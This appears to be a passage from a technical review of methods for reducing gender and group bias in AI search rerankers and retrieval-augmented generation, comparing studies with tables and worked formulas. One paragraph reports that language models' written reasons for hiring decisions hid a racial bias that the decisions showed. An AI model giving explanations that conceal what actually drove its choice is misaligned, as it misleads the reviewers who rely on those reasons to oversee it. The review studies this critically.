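Park and colleagues propose a remedy that changes only the reranker. They train a separate version for each topic, using the generator's replies to learn which documents help which candidate. Suppose the system favours men on agriculture. The method works as follows:

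1. Run the unchanged system on a set of validation questions to find which gender it favours on the topic. Here the correction must favour women.
2. Retrieve 30 documents for a training question. Give the generator the question with one document at a time, and sample five replies for each document, which makes 150 replies per question.
3. Count how often each document leads the generator to name only one candidate. Anna's biography might produce "Anna" in four of five replies, and Martin's might produce "Martin" in all five.
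4. Drop the documents that never lead to a single name, and form pairs from the rest. In each pair, the preferred document is the one with more replies for the disfavoured candidate, here Anna's biography. Each question supplies at most four pairs, and pairs with a large difference have a better chance of selection.
5. Train the reranker to score the preferred document higher, without letting its scores move too far from the original ones.
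6. Choose the training settings that give the smallest disparity on the validation questions without lowering accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

The training goal in step 5 uses the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one item beats the other. If a and b are the scores of the preferred and the other document, and a₀ and b₀ are their scores before training, the loss for one pair is:

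loss = −ln σ((a − b) / 1.5) + (λ / 2) × [(a − a₀)² + (b − b₀)²]

The function σ converts any number into a probability. If the preferred document scores one point below the other, its probability of winning is 0.34 and the first part of the loss is 1.08. If it scores one point above, the probability is 0.66 and the first part of the loss is 0.41. The second part, the anchor, penalises changes to the original scores. λ sets the strength of this penalty. Each topic needs its own LoRA adapter and its own copy of the reranker's final scoring layer, which together are less than 0.5% of the reranker's size.

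The method doesn't need gender labels for the documents, because the generator's answers show which candidate each document supports. But it discards any document that makes the generator answer "Both" every time, even though "Both" is correct. As a result, the training pairs never directly reward the correct answer, and only the anchor and the limit in step 6 protect accuracy.

### Results and comparisons

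The remedy reduced the average size of the disparity by 51% on RoMQA and by 40% on TREC, with almost no change in accuracy. Park and colleagues built all the training pairs from RoMQA, so the TREC result comes from a collection not used in training. The table compares the remedy with four other methods and two variants.

| Method | RoMQA disparity | RoMQA accuracy | TREC disparity | TREC accuracy |
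|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged system | 0.0169 | 55.1% | 0.0156 | 89.9% |
| Reranker trained for correct answers | 0.0170 | 56.1% | 0.0156 | 89.9% |
| Equal numbers of male and female documents | 0.0193 | 55.4% | 0.0112 | 92.1% |
| Embedding model trained towards one gender | 0.0162 | 54.3% | 0.0143 | 89.9% |
| The same, trained separately for each topic | 0.0118 | 54.8% | 0.0104 | 90.2% |
| Generator discouraged from sexist text | 0.0174 | 54.9% | 0.0166 | 89.4% |
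| Park and colleagues, one reranker for all topics | 0.0175 | 55.5% | 0.0135 | 90.1% |
| Park and colleagues, one reranker per topic | 0.0083 | 55.2% | 0.0094 | 90.2% |

Much of the benefit comes from treating topics separately. A single reranker trained on the same pairs corrected in the direction that most topics needed and slightly raised the average disparity on RoMQA. When Park and colleagues gave every topic the same direction of correction, the disparity for the Netherlands rose from 0.0194 to 0.0518. Training without the anchor reduced the average disparity only to 0.0142.

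On TREC, simply balancing the documents by gender was competitive with the new method. It reduced the disparity by 28% and raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, while the new method raised accuracy by 0.3 points. Park and colleagues suggest that balancing helped because it replaced documents that were not about people, which took up 32% of the places. Every document in RoMQA is already about a person, so balancing there mostly replaced a document about one uninvolved person with a document about another.

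### How far the remedy can be trusted

More than half of the improvement on RoMQA comes from human rights and Southeast Asia, which have only 15 and 21 questions. The many candidate pairs from each question share the same wording and often the same people, so they are not independent evidence. For actors and filmmakers, with 216 questions, the disparity fell only from 0.0211 to 0.0165.

The choice of topics also favours the method. Of 16 topics with enough data, Park and colleagues kept the nine on which the unchanged system favoured the same gender in both the validation and the test questions of each dataset. A search company would also have to handle topics like the other seven, which had no consistent bias to correct, and a correction based on a chance result could make the bias worse.

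Even among the nine topics, the preference changed direction between the two datasets for six. Answers about sociology, for example, favoured women in RoMQA and men in TREC. The preference therefore depends on the questions and the collection as well as the topic. Park and colleagues measured the direction again on TREC questions for their TREC test, and a company would likewise need suitable test questions for every new collection.

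The remedy makes the answers omit men and women more equally, but it does little to make omissions rarer. On RoMQA, the system named only one of the two correct candidates in 18.5% of replies before the remedy and 18.6% after it. On TREC, that share fell slightly, from 6.4% to 5.7%.

The reduction was smaller with other models. It was 33% with another reranker, 31% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the generator, and 33% with Llama-3-70B-Instruct. All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The study also covers only English and only two genders, as recorded in Wikidata, so it excludes non-binary people. Its multiple-choice questions name both candidates, whereas someone who asks an open question about agronomists depends on the system to find the names.

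*The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) also links the effect of retrieval to model size, reporting that retrieval often made answers less fair in models of up to about 8 billion parameters. A larger generator is not necessarily fairer, since Llama-3-70B-Instruct had an average disparity of 0.0302, almost twice that of the 8-billion-parameter version.

### Rankers that enforce exposure before generation

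Another approach is to fix the exposure of each group before the generator receives the documents. Tikoo (2026), in *Towards FairRAG*, tested this with 2,400 biographies of women and 2,400 of men from the 2022 TREC data. The system retrieved 50 biographies for a topic, passed five to GPT-4o-mini and asked it to list up to five role models or influential people, with a source for each. Tikoo compared four rankers in 80 trials each:

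- The standard ranker sorts the biographies by relevance.
- The random ranker draws them by chance, with better odds for more relevant ones.
- The count-based ranker aims to fill about half of the five places with women.
- The exposure-based ranker also draws by chance, but adjusts the odds after each place to keep women's share of exposure near 50%.

| Ranker | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of cited sources | Answers with correct sources |
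|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Random | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| Count-based | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Exposure-based | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

Women received an eighth of the exposure under the standard ranker, although the collection had equal numbers of women and men. The random ranker did not help, because it used the same relevance scores. The last column shows how many of the people in an answer had a correct source among the supplied documents.

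The exposure-based ranker brought exposure close to parity, but women made up 63% of the sources cited in the answers. Tikoo attributes such differences to the generator's preference for certain sources. Part of the gap may come from how the two shares are calculated, since exposure gives more weight to higher ranks while every citation counts equally. If women hold ranks 2, 4 and 5 in a list of five, they have 49% of the exposure under the usual logarithmic weights. A generator that cites all five documents would give them 60% of the citations, even with no preference for them.

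The exposure-based ranker also lowered the share of correct sources by 25.5 percentage points. Tikoo attributes this drop to the less relevant biographies that the ranker moved up. The count-based ranker more than doubled women's share of the cited sources without this drop, so it may be the better compromise for an answer that draws on all five documents. The trial used one small generator, and a real collection is unlikely to have equal numbers of women and men.

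### What a fair ranking is worth

A fair ranking gives the generator access to both groups, but does not guarantee a fair answer. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe the relationship with a simple formula:

bias of the answers = sum over positions (weight × bias of the documents at that position) + the generator's own bias

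For gender, the bias at a position is the share of questions with a man's document there minus the share with a woman's. If every position is balanced, the weighted sum of these biases is 0, but the answers still have the generator's own bias. Suppose that bias is 0.10 in favour of men and the first position has a weight of 0.5. If the other positions stay balanced, the ranker would have to put a woman's document first for 60% of the questions to balance the answers. Balanced answers may therefore require a ranking that is unfair by the usual measures.

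Zhao and colleagues estimated the weights by changing the mix of documents at each position and recording the answers. They then searched for the most relevant documents that kept the predicted bias within 0.1 of zero. Each of the 220 gender questions offered a man and a woman with the same occupation, such as the philosophers Plato and Susanne Langer. Positive values in the table favour men; the paper uses the opposite signs.

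| Generator | No documents | Five documents, ranked by relevance | Five documents, adjusted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.09 |

The ranking clearly had a large effect, because most of the biographies it supplied were about men. But the low values in the "no documents" column are partly misleading, because refusals count as neutral. Without documents, Gemma refused to choose in 97% of cases and Mistral in all of them. With five documents, Gemma refused in 54% of cases and Mistral in 5%.

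The adjusted ranking met the target of 0.1 in 17 of 24 tests on gender and politics, which used two, three or five documents. It failed when the formula predicted the answers poorly, as it did for Gemma. Some weights were negative, so a document about a woman at a position with a negative weight made the generator more likely to choose a man.

The political tests show more clearly that a generator can override its sources. The collection held equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements, and the top document leaned liberal by only 0.12. With five documents, the answers leaned liberal by 0.14 to 0.42, depending on the generator. The ranker had to favour conservative statements to make the answers balanced. This would be hard to justify if the system also showed readers the ranked sources, because that list would be slanted.

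More exposure for a group's documents does not guarantee better answers about that group. *Who Benefits from RAG?* had models write Wikipedia articles from the articles' titles and compared the results with the real articles. Retrieval improved the average score but usually widened the differences between groups. When Gemma wrote about geography with documents from BM25, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring popularity groups grew from 8.3 to 20.8 points on a 100-point scale of overlap with the real text. In some tests, groups with more exposure had lower accuracy.

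A correction also works only for the generator it was designed for. For actors and filmmakers in RoMQA, Llama-3-8B-Instruct favoured men and Llama-3-70B-Instruct favoured women. If a company trained its reranker to offset the smaller model's bias towards men and then upgraded to the larger model, the reranker could push the answers further towards women.

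## Trials of retraining the ranker

Developers train a ranker by showing it queries with documents of known relevance, measuring its errors with a formula called a loss, and adjusting its weights to reduce the loss. An ordinary loss ignores gender and origin, but if most of the relevant passages in the training data contain the word "he", the ranker can lower its loss by scoring such passages higher. It may then do the same for queries that have nothing to do with gender. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) lists unbalanced training data and biased human judgements among the known sources of gender bias, but says it is still unclear how the bias spreads through a model's components.

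Developers can counter this by changing the training examples or by adding a term to the loss that penalizes reliance on gender. Park and colleagues, who trained a separate reranker for each topic, argue that the reranker is the best place for such a correction. Retraining the first search could make it miss relevant documents, while retraining a reranker leaves the candidate pool unchanged. A reranker also reads the query and the document together, so it can consider whom the document is about.

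### Balanced pairs for Mistral-7b

After their audit found that Mistral-7b often preferred one group in pairs of equally relevant articles, Wang and colleagues tried to remove the preference with LoRA. They sampled about 140,000 pairs for each of their three datasets and balanced the answers between the two groups. They trained on 80% of the queries and tested on the rest. They used the smallest adapter LoRA allows, changed only the model's attention weights, and trained for about 30 hours on one NVIDIA A100 processor.

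The pairwise ratios moved closer to 1.0 in all three datasets. The retrained model also gave the same answer less often when the researchers swapped the two articles. Wang and colleagues interpret this lower consistency as a sign of fairness, because less predictable answers leave less room for systematic bias.

The table shows Mistral-7b's results before retraining. The last column adds the two published shares for each test, again assuming that these shares include only pairs in which the model chose the same article both times.

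| Test | Ratio | Same choice in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Gender 2022, relevant pairs | 0.42 | 34% |
| Gender 2022, irrelevant pairs | 0.87 | 25% |
| Location 2022, relevant pairs | 1.68 | 67% |
| Location 2022, irrelevant pairs | 1.03 | 38% |
| Location 2021, relevant pairs | 1.60 | 67% |
| Location 2021, irrelevant pairs | 0.65 | 41% |

In four of the six tests, Mistral-7b's consistency was already below the 50% expected from random guessing. If it fell further in those tests, random guessing cannot be the reason, and the model must have relied more on the order of the articles in the prompt.

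The training data could well have this effect. If both articles in a pair are equally relevant and each group wins half the time, neither relevance nor gender predicts the right answer. The usual loss for language models is then lowest, at an average of 0.69, when the model gives each article a probability of 50%. A model that always gave the man a probability of 90% would average 1.20. Training therefore removes the preference for men, but once the probabilities are almost equal, a slight bias towards the first article in the prompt is enough to decide the answer.

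Choosing at random between two equally relevant people is fair, since each comes first half the time, but a ranker that follows the order of the prompt passes on whatever order the first search produced. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) treats this sensitivity to order as an error. It retrained Zephyr, an instruction-tuned model built on Mistral, on data designed to make the model depend less on where a passage appears.

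Wang and colleagues do not report how well the retrained model recognised relevant articles. This is a serious gap, because the ratio test only uses pairs with equal relevance, and choosing at random would score 1.0 on it. If the training pairs were all of this kind too, the model was never trained to rank a relevant article above an irrelevant one, and it may have become worse at this. The researchers could have tested for this by pairing a relevant article about a woman with an irrelevant one about a man, and vice versa. They also did not repeat the whole-list test, and they name better ranking performance as a goal for future work.

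The test also used few queries, about nine for 2022 and eleven for 2021 (a fifth of each year's total), although each query supplied thousands of pairs. The irrelevant candidates for one query were relevant to other queries, so some articles could have appeared in both training and testing. The trial shows that retraining that takes little compute can change a measured preference, but it is not evidence that the retrained ranker is usable.

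### The same history under different names

In *A Study of Implicit Ranking Unfairness in Large Language Models*, Xu and colleagues retrained Llama 2 so that its rankings would depend less on the searcher's name. They used a form of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing training examples. Suppose a user who usually reads farming news opened an article about drought. If one copy of this example names the user Anna and another Martin, and the drought article is the right answer in both, the name doesn't help the model predict the right answer.

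The researchers had more than 2,000 names, so copying every example for every name would be expensive. They chose a few names in the following way:

1. Collect the rankings that a language model produces for each name.
2. Take two items from a ranking, one placed above the other, and train a small network to guess the group of the name from this pair. The paper calls this step pairwise regression.
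3. Measure how wrong the network's guesses are for each name, and select a fixed number of names from each group.
4. Copy each training example once for every selected name, and retrain Llama 2 on the copies with LoRA.

The paper is inconsistent about which names to select. The text describes names from which the group is easy to infer, but the formula selects those with the highest loss, from which it is hardest to infer. If the network gives the correct gender a probability of 0.9 for Jack and 0.3 for Emily, the losses are 0.11 and 1.20, so the formula would select Emily. Both choices are defensible, because easy names have the clearest effect on the ranking, while the model may learn something from hard names that it would not learn from typical cases. But anyone repeating the experiment needs to know which one the researchers used.

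Xu and colleagues compared their method with four others: learning from ChatGPT's answers, giving less weight to popular items, adding copies with explicit group labels such as "male", and learning a prompt that encourages fairness. The table compares their method with the fairest of these four for each task. U is the measure of unfairness from their audit, and lower values are fairer. All figures are for the top five items.

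| Task and attribute | Fairest other method | Its U | Its nDCG | U with chosen names | nDCG with chosen names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, gender | Learned prompt | 0.0276 | 0.596 | 0.0219 | 0.596 |
| News, race | Learned prompt | 0.0297 | 0.527 | 0.0287 | 0.551 |
| Jobs, gender | Copies with labels | 0.0264 | 0.644 | 0.0226 | 0.637 |
| Jobs, race | Copies with labels | 0.0235 | 0.679 | 0.0190 | 0.675 |

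Unfairness was 14% to 21% lower in three of the four comparisons, but only 3% lower for news and race. The paper reports that the method lowered accuracy by around 1% to 2% compared with the most accurate alternative, which is often not the fairest one, but the loss was 4.4% for the top three news items in the race test. Compared with the fairest alternative, the method lost at most about 1% of nDCG for the top five and gained 4% in one case.

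However, the comparison does not include Llama 2 without fairness training, so the total effect of the method is unknown. It also leaves out a simpler remedy, removing the name from the prompt. In a separate test on job advertisements, nDCG for the top three was 0.495 without names, 0.500 with men's names and 0.502 with women's. For news it was 0.460 without names and 0.463 with men's, but 0.659 with women's, a jump that the paper does not explain. If a name adds little or nothing to accuracy, a search company has no reason to include it and then retrain the model to ignore it.

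Xu and colleagues explain their result by noting that the vectors for the names, and those for words like "male" and "female", moved closer together during training. They measured these distances after compressing the vectors with t-SNE, a charting technique that does not preserve distances reliably, so this is weak evidence. The paper also does not describe a test with names absent from the training data, which would show whether the model had learned to ignore names in general or only those it was trained on.

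### A penalty for gendered documents

Another approach changes the loss itself. Seyedsalehi, Zihayat and Bagheri, in *A Regularization Framework for Gender Bias Mitigation in Dense Neural Rankers*, started from a standard loss for a pair of documents, one relevant and one irrelevant. If their scores are s⁺ and s⁻, then:

loss = max(0, m − s⁺ + s⁻)

The margin m is the lead that the relevant document should have. Once it has this lead, the loss is 0 and the pair no longer affects training. The researchers added a bias term b for each document, with a weight λ:

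loss = max(0, m − (s⁺ + λb⁺) + (s⁻ + λb⁻))

Suppose the query is "how to test soil". The relevant passage describes a farmer who tests his field, and the irrelevant one is about tractor prices and mentions nobody. Let b be 1 for a passage with words of only one gender and 0 for all others. The passages score 0.6 and 0.2 respectively, and the margin and λ are both 0.5. The ordinary loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1, so training would raise the farmer passage's score slightly. With the bias term, the result is 0.5 − (0.6 + 0.5) + 0.2 = −0.4, which counts as 0, so training on this pair doesn't change the ranker.

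The method penalises a document by adding to its score, but only during training. A relevant document then looks as if it already ranks high enough, so training raises it less. An irrelevant document looks as if it ranks too high, so training pushes it further down. The table shows all four cases with the same scores.

| Passages with words of one gender | Lead the relevant passage needs | Loss |
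|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Only the relevant one | 0 | 0 |
| Only the irrelevant one | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The example follows the paper's explanation, in which any gender lean counts against a document. The printed formula instead sets b to 1 for a passage with only female words and to −1 for a passage with only male words, so it would demote passages about women and promote those about men. The experiments reduced the male lean of the results, which suggests the researchers did not use the formula as printed.

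The sign affects which documents rank higher. If a lean toward either gender counts against a document, biographies of female and male agronomists both drop in the ranking relative to passages that mention nobody. If only male words count against it, the women's biographies rise. Penalizing both makes results neutral by showing fewer people, which may suit a question about soil but would be useless to an editor looking for biographies.

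### What the penalties cost

Seyedsalehi and colleagues trained two small models, BERT-mini and ELECTRA-small, on 3 million query-passage pairs from MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages. They tried penalizing gendered documents and rewarding neutral ones, applying each method to relevant documents, irrelevant documents or both. They measured relevance with mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which gives a query 1 point if the first relevant passage is at rank 1, half a point at rank 2, and so on. Male lean is the simpler, Boolean version of Average Rank Bias (ARaB), the measure based on gendered words. The table shows the changes for the top ten results on the 1,765 queries that mention no gender.

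| Change to the loss | BERT-mini, MRR | BERT-mini, male lean | ELECTRA-small, MRR | ELECTRA-small, male lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, relevant documents | +1% | −67% | +3% | −78% |
| Penalty, irrelevant documents | −8% | −36% | −18% | −89% |
| Penalty, both | −4% | −37% | −4% | −94% |
| Reward, relevant documents | −13% | −88% | −26% | −68% |
| Reward, irrelevant documents | −28% | −79% | −12% | −64% |
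| Reward, both | −3% | −38% | −6% | −86% |

The version that penalised gendered relevant documents was the only one that did not lower MRR in either model. On a second set of 215 queries, where biased results could reinforce gender norms, it raised the two models' MRR by 11% and 13%. BERT-mini's MRR rose from 0.18 to about 0.20, but two earlier papers report 0.205 and 0.216 for ordinary versions of the same small model on these queries, so part of the improvement may come from a weak starting point. Raising λ reduced bias further but steadily lowered MRR.

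A larger reduction in male lean is not always better, although the paper treats it that way. With rewards for both kinds of documents, the male lean of ELECTRA-small on the 215 queries fell by 141%. A fall of 100% would have brought it to zero, so the top ten now leaned female.

The method was much less effective in the pointwise version, which trains on one document at a time. There, the penalty on relevant documents reduced BERT-mini's male lean by only 9% on the 1,765 queries, compared with 67% in the pairwise version. Seyedsalehi and colleagues also say the method is not ready for listwise training, because the adjustments for different documents in a list can cancel each other out.

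### Earlier methods for small rankers

The first trial, by Rekabsaz and colleagues, used adversarial training. They attached a second network to a BERT reranker and trained it to detect whether a query and passage were gendered from the reranker's internal summary of them. At the same time, they trained the reranker to make this detector fail. If the detector can no longer find any information about gender in the summary, the relevance score cannot depend on gender. In a pilot study, they had tried deleting gendered words from the queries and passages, but this did not make the rankings fairer.

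On the 215 queries, the larger of the researchers' two rerankers rose from 0.854 to 0.931 on NFaiRR, the measure of neutrality, but its nDCG fell by more than a fifth, from 0.252 to 0.197. A milder version reached 0.900 on NFaiRR with no loss of nDCG. The researchers chose the milder version from 80 trained variants by cross-validation, using some of the 215 queries to choose and the others to test. Even the strongest version was less neutral than a random order of the candidate pool, which would score 0.948 because many passages contain few or no gendered words.

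A simpler method changes only the irrelevant training examples. In *A Light-weight Strategy for Restraining Gender Biases in Neural Rankers*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues trained rankers with 20 irrelevant passages per query, choosing up to 60% of them for their strongly gendered language. For BERT-base, a larger version of BERT, NFaiRR on the 1,765 queries rose from 0.776 to 0.867, while MRR fell from 0.349 to 0.327. For BERT-mini, the method lowered MRR on the 215 queries only from 0.205 to 0.200, whereas adversarial training lowered it to 0.152. But adversarial training reduced the male lean more.

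This method could also teach a ranker that text about people is irrelevant if most of the irrelevant examples contain "he" or "she". The researchers saw signs of this problem, since relevance dropped significantly when more than 60% of the examples were strongly gendered.

Neutrality regularisation adds a penalty for high-scoring documents that are not neutral. *Mitigating Bias in Search Results Through Contextual Document Reranking and Neutrality Regularization* (2022) applies it while scoring many candidates together, and reports better relevance than adversarial training for the same reduction in bias. In their comparison, Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that this method greatly reduced bias but also markedly lowered MRR.

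Other losses aim for equal treatment of groups instead of neutral documents. *Debiasing Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Models* (2022) penalises the squared difference between the scores of documents of different genders. This would bring the scores of equally relevant women and men closer together, but also those of a highly relevant woman and a barely relevant man. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) penalises unequal exposure only among the top places. This avoids a weakness of whole-list averages, which can look fair when the first page is not.

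Some newer methods let the operator choose the strength of the correction after training. *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters* (2024) adds small modules to a model and includes a setting that ranges from no correction to full correction. *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* represents text through several components called senses and reduces the weight of the two most sensitive to gender. A search engine could use a strong correction for "how to become CEO" and none for "pregnancy", if it can tell the two kinds of query apart.

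### From small encoders to instruction-tuned models

Most of these methods come from work on small encoders, models that turn text into numbers but do not generate text. BERT-mini has about 11 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for Mistral-7b. No one appears to have tried adversarial removal, neutrality regularisation or the penalties of Seyedsalehi and colleagues on an instruction-tuned ranker.

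In principle, the penalties could work with any model that produces a score, such as the probability of "yes" in pointwise ranking. A developer could compare two of these scores in the pairwise loss and retrain the model with LoRA. The penalties would be harder to apply to a listwise model that writes "2 > 3 > 1", although the study of position bias trained such a model partly with a loss based on pairs of passages. The results also might not carry over to large models. A large model can recognise a person's gender in many more ways, including through knowledge of individual names, and a penalty based on words like "he" may miss them.

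*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026), the closest attempt with large language models, adds fairness constraints to the training of reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a chatbot's replies. Choosing the better of two replies resembles pairwise ranking, but success with reward models would not show that a document ranker would stay accurate under the same constraints.

### Labels, groups and unfamiliar topics

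Every trial on documents or names required a group label for each example, even if it came only from a word list. Wang and colleagues used the labels in the Fair Ranking data, Xu and colleagues used lists of names by gender, race and continent, and most of the encoder studies counted gendered words. Group labels are easy to produce for passages with "he" or "she", but much harder for religion, disability or sexuality. Park and colleagues needed no document labels, but they needed questions with one known woman and one known man.

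Almost all of these trials treated gender as either female or male. Seyedsalehi and colleagues acknowledge that their data and measures exclude people who are neither women nor men. Xu and colleagues tested three racial groups as well as gender, and Wang and colleagues compared Europeans with everyone else. None of these trials tested whether correcting for gender changed how the ranker treated another group, for example by replacing biographies of men with biographies of women from the same few countries.

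The rankers were also tested on few unfamiliar topics. Wang and colleagues used new queries from the same competition, and Seyedsalehi and colleagues used other queries from MS MARCO. Both query sets consist of questions to which gender should not matter. But for a search about ovarian cancer, documents about women should rank higher, and a ranker that had learned to avoid gendered text might push the best answers down. Bigdeli and colleagues came closest to checking this. They found a 2.8% loss in MRR for BERT-base on the general MS MARCO queries, but did not report searches about women's or men's health separately.

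Retraining also requires access to a model's weights. Xu and colleagues could study ChatGPT's rankings but had to use Llama 2 to test retraining. A company that rents a commercial reranker likewise depends on the provider to retrain it.

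## Trials of changing the prompt, the scores or the final order

A company that cannot retrain its reranker can still rewrite the prompt or reorder the results. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can also change how the model calculates scores.

### Telling the model to be fair

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) tested three such sentences with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave each model ten items from a person's history of news or job advertisements and asked for five new titles that might suit the person. The prompt used either "this user" or words that hinted at gender or age, such as "her" or "a senior citizen". The first fairness sentence told the model that it was an unbiased recommender, the second asked it to reflect on possible biases, and the third named the attribute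 to ignore.

The researchers compared each group's results with those for "this user" and measured how much the similarity varied between groups. In the best case, when Llama recommended jobs to different age groups, asking it to reflect on bias cut this variation by 74%, from 0.208 to 0.054. But accuracy for the same age groups fell by either 11% or 29%, which is unclear because the column labels in the paper's accuracy table do not match its text.

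All three sentences made Gemma's job recommendations less equal by gender. The gap between groups rose from 0.061 to between 0.167 and 0.180. When the prompt said "her" and told the models not to be biased about gender, they recommended more news about women's achievements and women's sport. The instruction may have drawn attention to gender, which the models were supposed to ignore.

An instruction can also work in a simple test and fail in a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender. With a simple prompt and any of four anti-bias instructions, the racial gap in acceptance rates was close to zero. When the researchers added a description of the employer from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini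 2.5 Flash accepted Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones, despite the same instructions. Asking the models to reason first removed this gap, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models' written reasons never mentioned race or gender, so a reviewer reading them would not have noticed the bias.

Sinhababu and colleagues tested document ranking, which neither of those studies did. They told GPT-4o-mini to rank passages "based on their fairness" and without discrimination. In three of four tests, the rankings were less fair than those from an ordinary relevance prompt. The instruction did not say which groups mattered or what mix to aim for, so a more specific one might have done better. Tamber and Lin's rule for harmful passages had a much stronger effect, perhaps because a judge can recognise harm in a single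 passage, while group fairness depends on the whole list.

### Showing the model a fair ranking

Sinhababu and colleagues' own method replaces the instruction with an example. For the query "Agriculture", it would work like this:

1. Search a log of about 800,000 past queries for similar ones, such as "history of farming". Among the closest matches, choose the query whose results already have a mix of groups near the target.
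2. Retrieve 20 documents for this past query.
3. Split them by group, for example into biographies of women and of men, and keep each group in order of relevance.
4. Build a new list from the top. For each place, compare the best remaining document from every group and take the one that brings the mix so far closest to the target.
5. Put the past query, its documents in random order and the finished ranking into the prompt, followed by "Agriculture" and its documents. The instruction still says only to rank by relevance.

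Step 4 measures the distance from the target with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ target share × log(target share / share in the list so far)

Suppose the target is half women and the first search ranked three men above three women. A single document can't match the target, so the two groups tie for first place, which could go to the most relevant man. A woman comes second because that makes the mix equal, and the ranking continues to alternate. The divergence is infinite while a group is missing, so the method introduces each group early, even one with a small target share.

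The model never sees the group labels. Only the example documents need them, and a search company can prepare the examples in advance.

The best version of the method took its target from the mix of groups in the whole collection. About 19% of the biographies in the 2022 Wikipedia collection are of women, so an example built this way would show roughly one woman for every four men. Ekstrand and colleagues rejected this kind of target because it preserves Wikipedia's existing gaps.

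### What the examples changed

The table shows scores for the top ten results after GPT-4o-mini reranked 100 documents retrieved by BM25. The groups are women and men in TREC Fair 2022, and arguments for and against a proposition in Touché.

| Method | Touché, nDCG | Touché, AWRF | Fair 2022, nDCG | Fair 2022, AWRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.253 | 0.481 | 0.497 | 0.490 |
| Relevance instruction, no example | 0.259 | 0.538 | 0.569 | 0.549 |
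| Fairness instruction | 0.226 | 0.522 | 0.567 | 0.531 |
| Relevance instruction, fair example | 0.261 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| Relevance instruction, inverted example | 0.260 | 0.520 | 0.572 | 0.550 |

The reported fairness gain of up to 20.6% is the difference on Touché between BM25 and reranking with the fair example. More than half of that gain came from reranking with GPT-4o-mini, which raised AWRF to 0.538 without an example. The example itself added 7.9% on Touché and 3.7% on Fair 2022, but the gain on Fair 2022 was not statistically significant. Relevance did not fall on either collection.

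The researchers inverted the examples by swapping the groups' proportions, so that a 3-to-2 mix became 2 to 3. AWRF on Touché then fell below the score without an example, and the gain on Fair 2022 disappeared. This is good evidence that the model responds to the mix of groups in the example and does not simply benefit from having one. The example's similarity to the current query also matters, since using the same example for every query lowered AWRF on Touché to 0.480.

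The gains also depended on the set-up. When the example listed its documents in BM25's order rather than at random, AWRF on Touché was 0.541, almost the same as without an example. Llama-3.1-70B became slightly less fair on Fair 2022 with an example, falling from 0.506 to 0.491. When the first search used ColBERT, which compares embeddings of individual words, the example raised AWRF on Touché from 0.220 to 0.260, still below the 0.299 of ColBERT's own order. Samuel and colleagues likewise found that the first search largely determines how exposure is shared.

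Some of the AWRF scores are also suspiciously low. With ColBERT as the first search, GPT-4o-mini's average gender scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.23, depending on the prompt. A list scored on two groups cannot get below 0.69 against an equal target, or below 0.38 against a target of 19% women. The researchers may have given a score of 0 to lists without any labelled biographies. If so, a model could raise the average by adding one labelled biography to such a list, and part of the reported gain might not reflect better balance between women and men.

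### Reducing the influence of gender inside the model

The Backpack ranker changes the calculation of the score. A Backpack model gives every word several sense vectors, which are lists of numbers that each represent one aspect of the word. These vectors are the same in every text. The model represents a passage by adding them up, with weights that depend on the context:

output at word i = Σ over words j and senses s (weight of s for i and j × sense vector s of word j)

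*Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* describes how to find the senses that carry gender. The researchers took word pairs such as "he" and "she" and, for each sense, calculated the cosine similarity of the two words' vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The two senses with the lowest average similarity separate the genders most clearly, so the ranker multiplies them by a number λ below 1.

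Suppose there are only two senses. The first is (1, 0) for both "he" and "she", while the second is (0, 1) for "he" and (0, −1) for "she". If both senses have a weight of 1, they add up to (1, 1) for "he" and (1, −1) for "she", which are 2 apart. With λ at 0.5, the second sense counts half as much and the distance shrinks to 1. With λ at 0, the two words become identical, so replacing "he" with "she" no longer changes the score. In a real model, other senses may still carry information about gender.

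Setting λ to 0.5 lowered the 170-million-parameter ranker's nDCG on ordinary web queries from 0.402 to 0.395, still above the 0.384 of a GPT-2 ranker of the same size. On the 1,765 queries that mention no gender, the simpler version of Average Rank Bias for the top ten fell from 0.047 to 0.042, a modest reduction of about 11%. BM25 scored 0.044. The paper does not report the GPT-2 ranker's bias, so it is unclear whether the Backpack design is less biased to begin with. An operator can change λ without retraining, but the researchers first had to train the ranker on about 530,000 queries.

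The method does not transfer directly to ordinary instruction-tuned models because they have no fixed sense vectors. Models such as Llama and Mistral pass each word through many layers that repeatedly mix it with the surrounding words. The result is not a weighted sum of separate parts, so there is no single weight for gender that an operator could lower. To use the method, a company would have to build a large Backpack model from scratch and train it to follow instructions.

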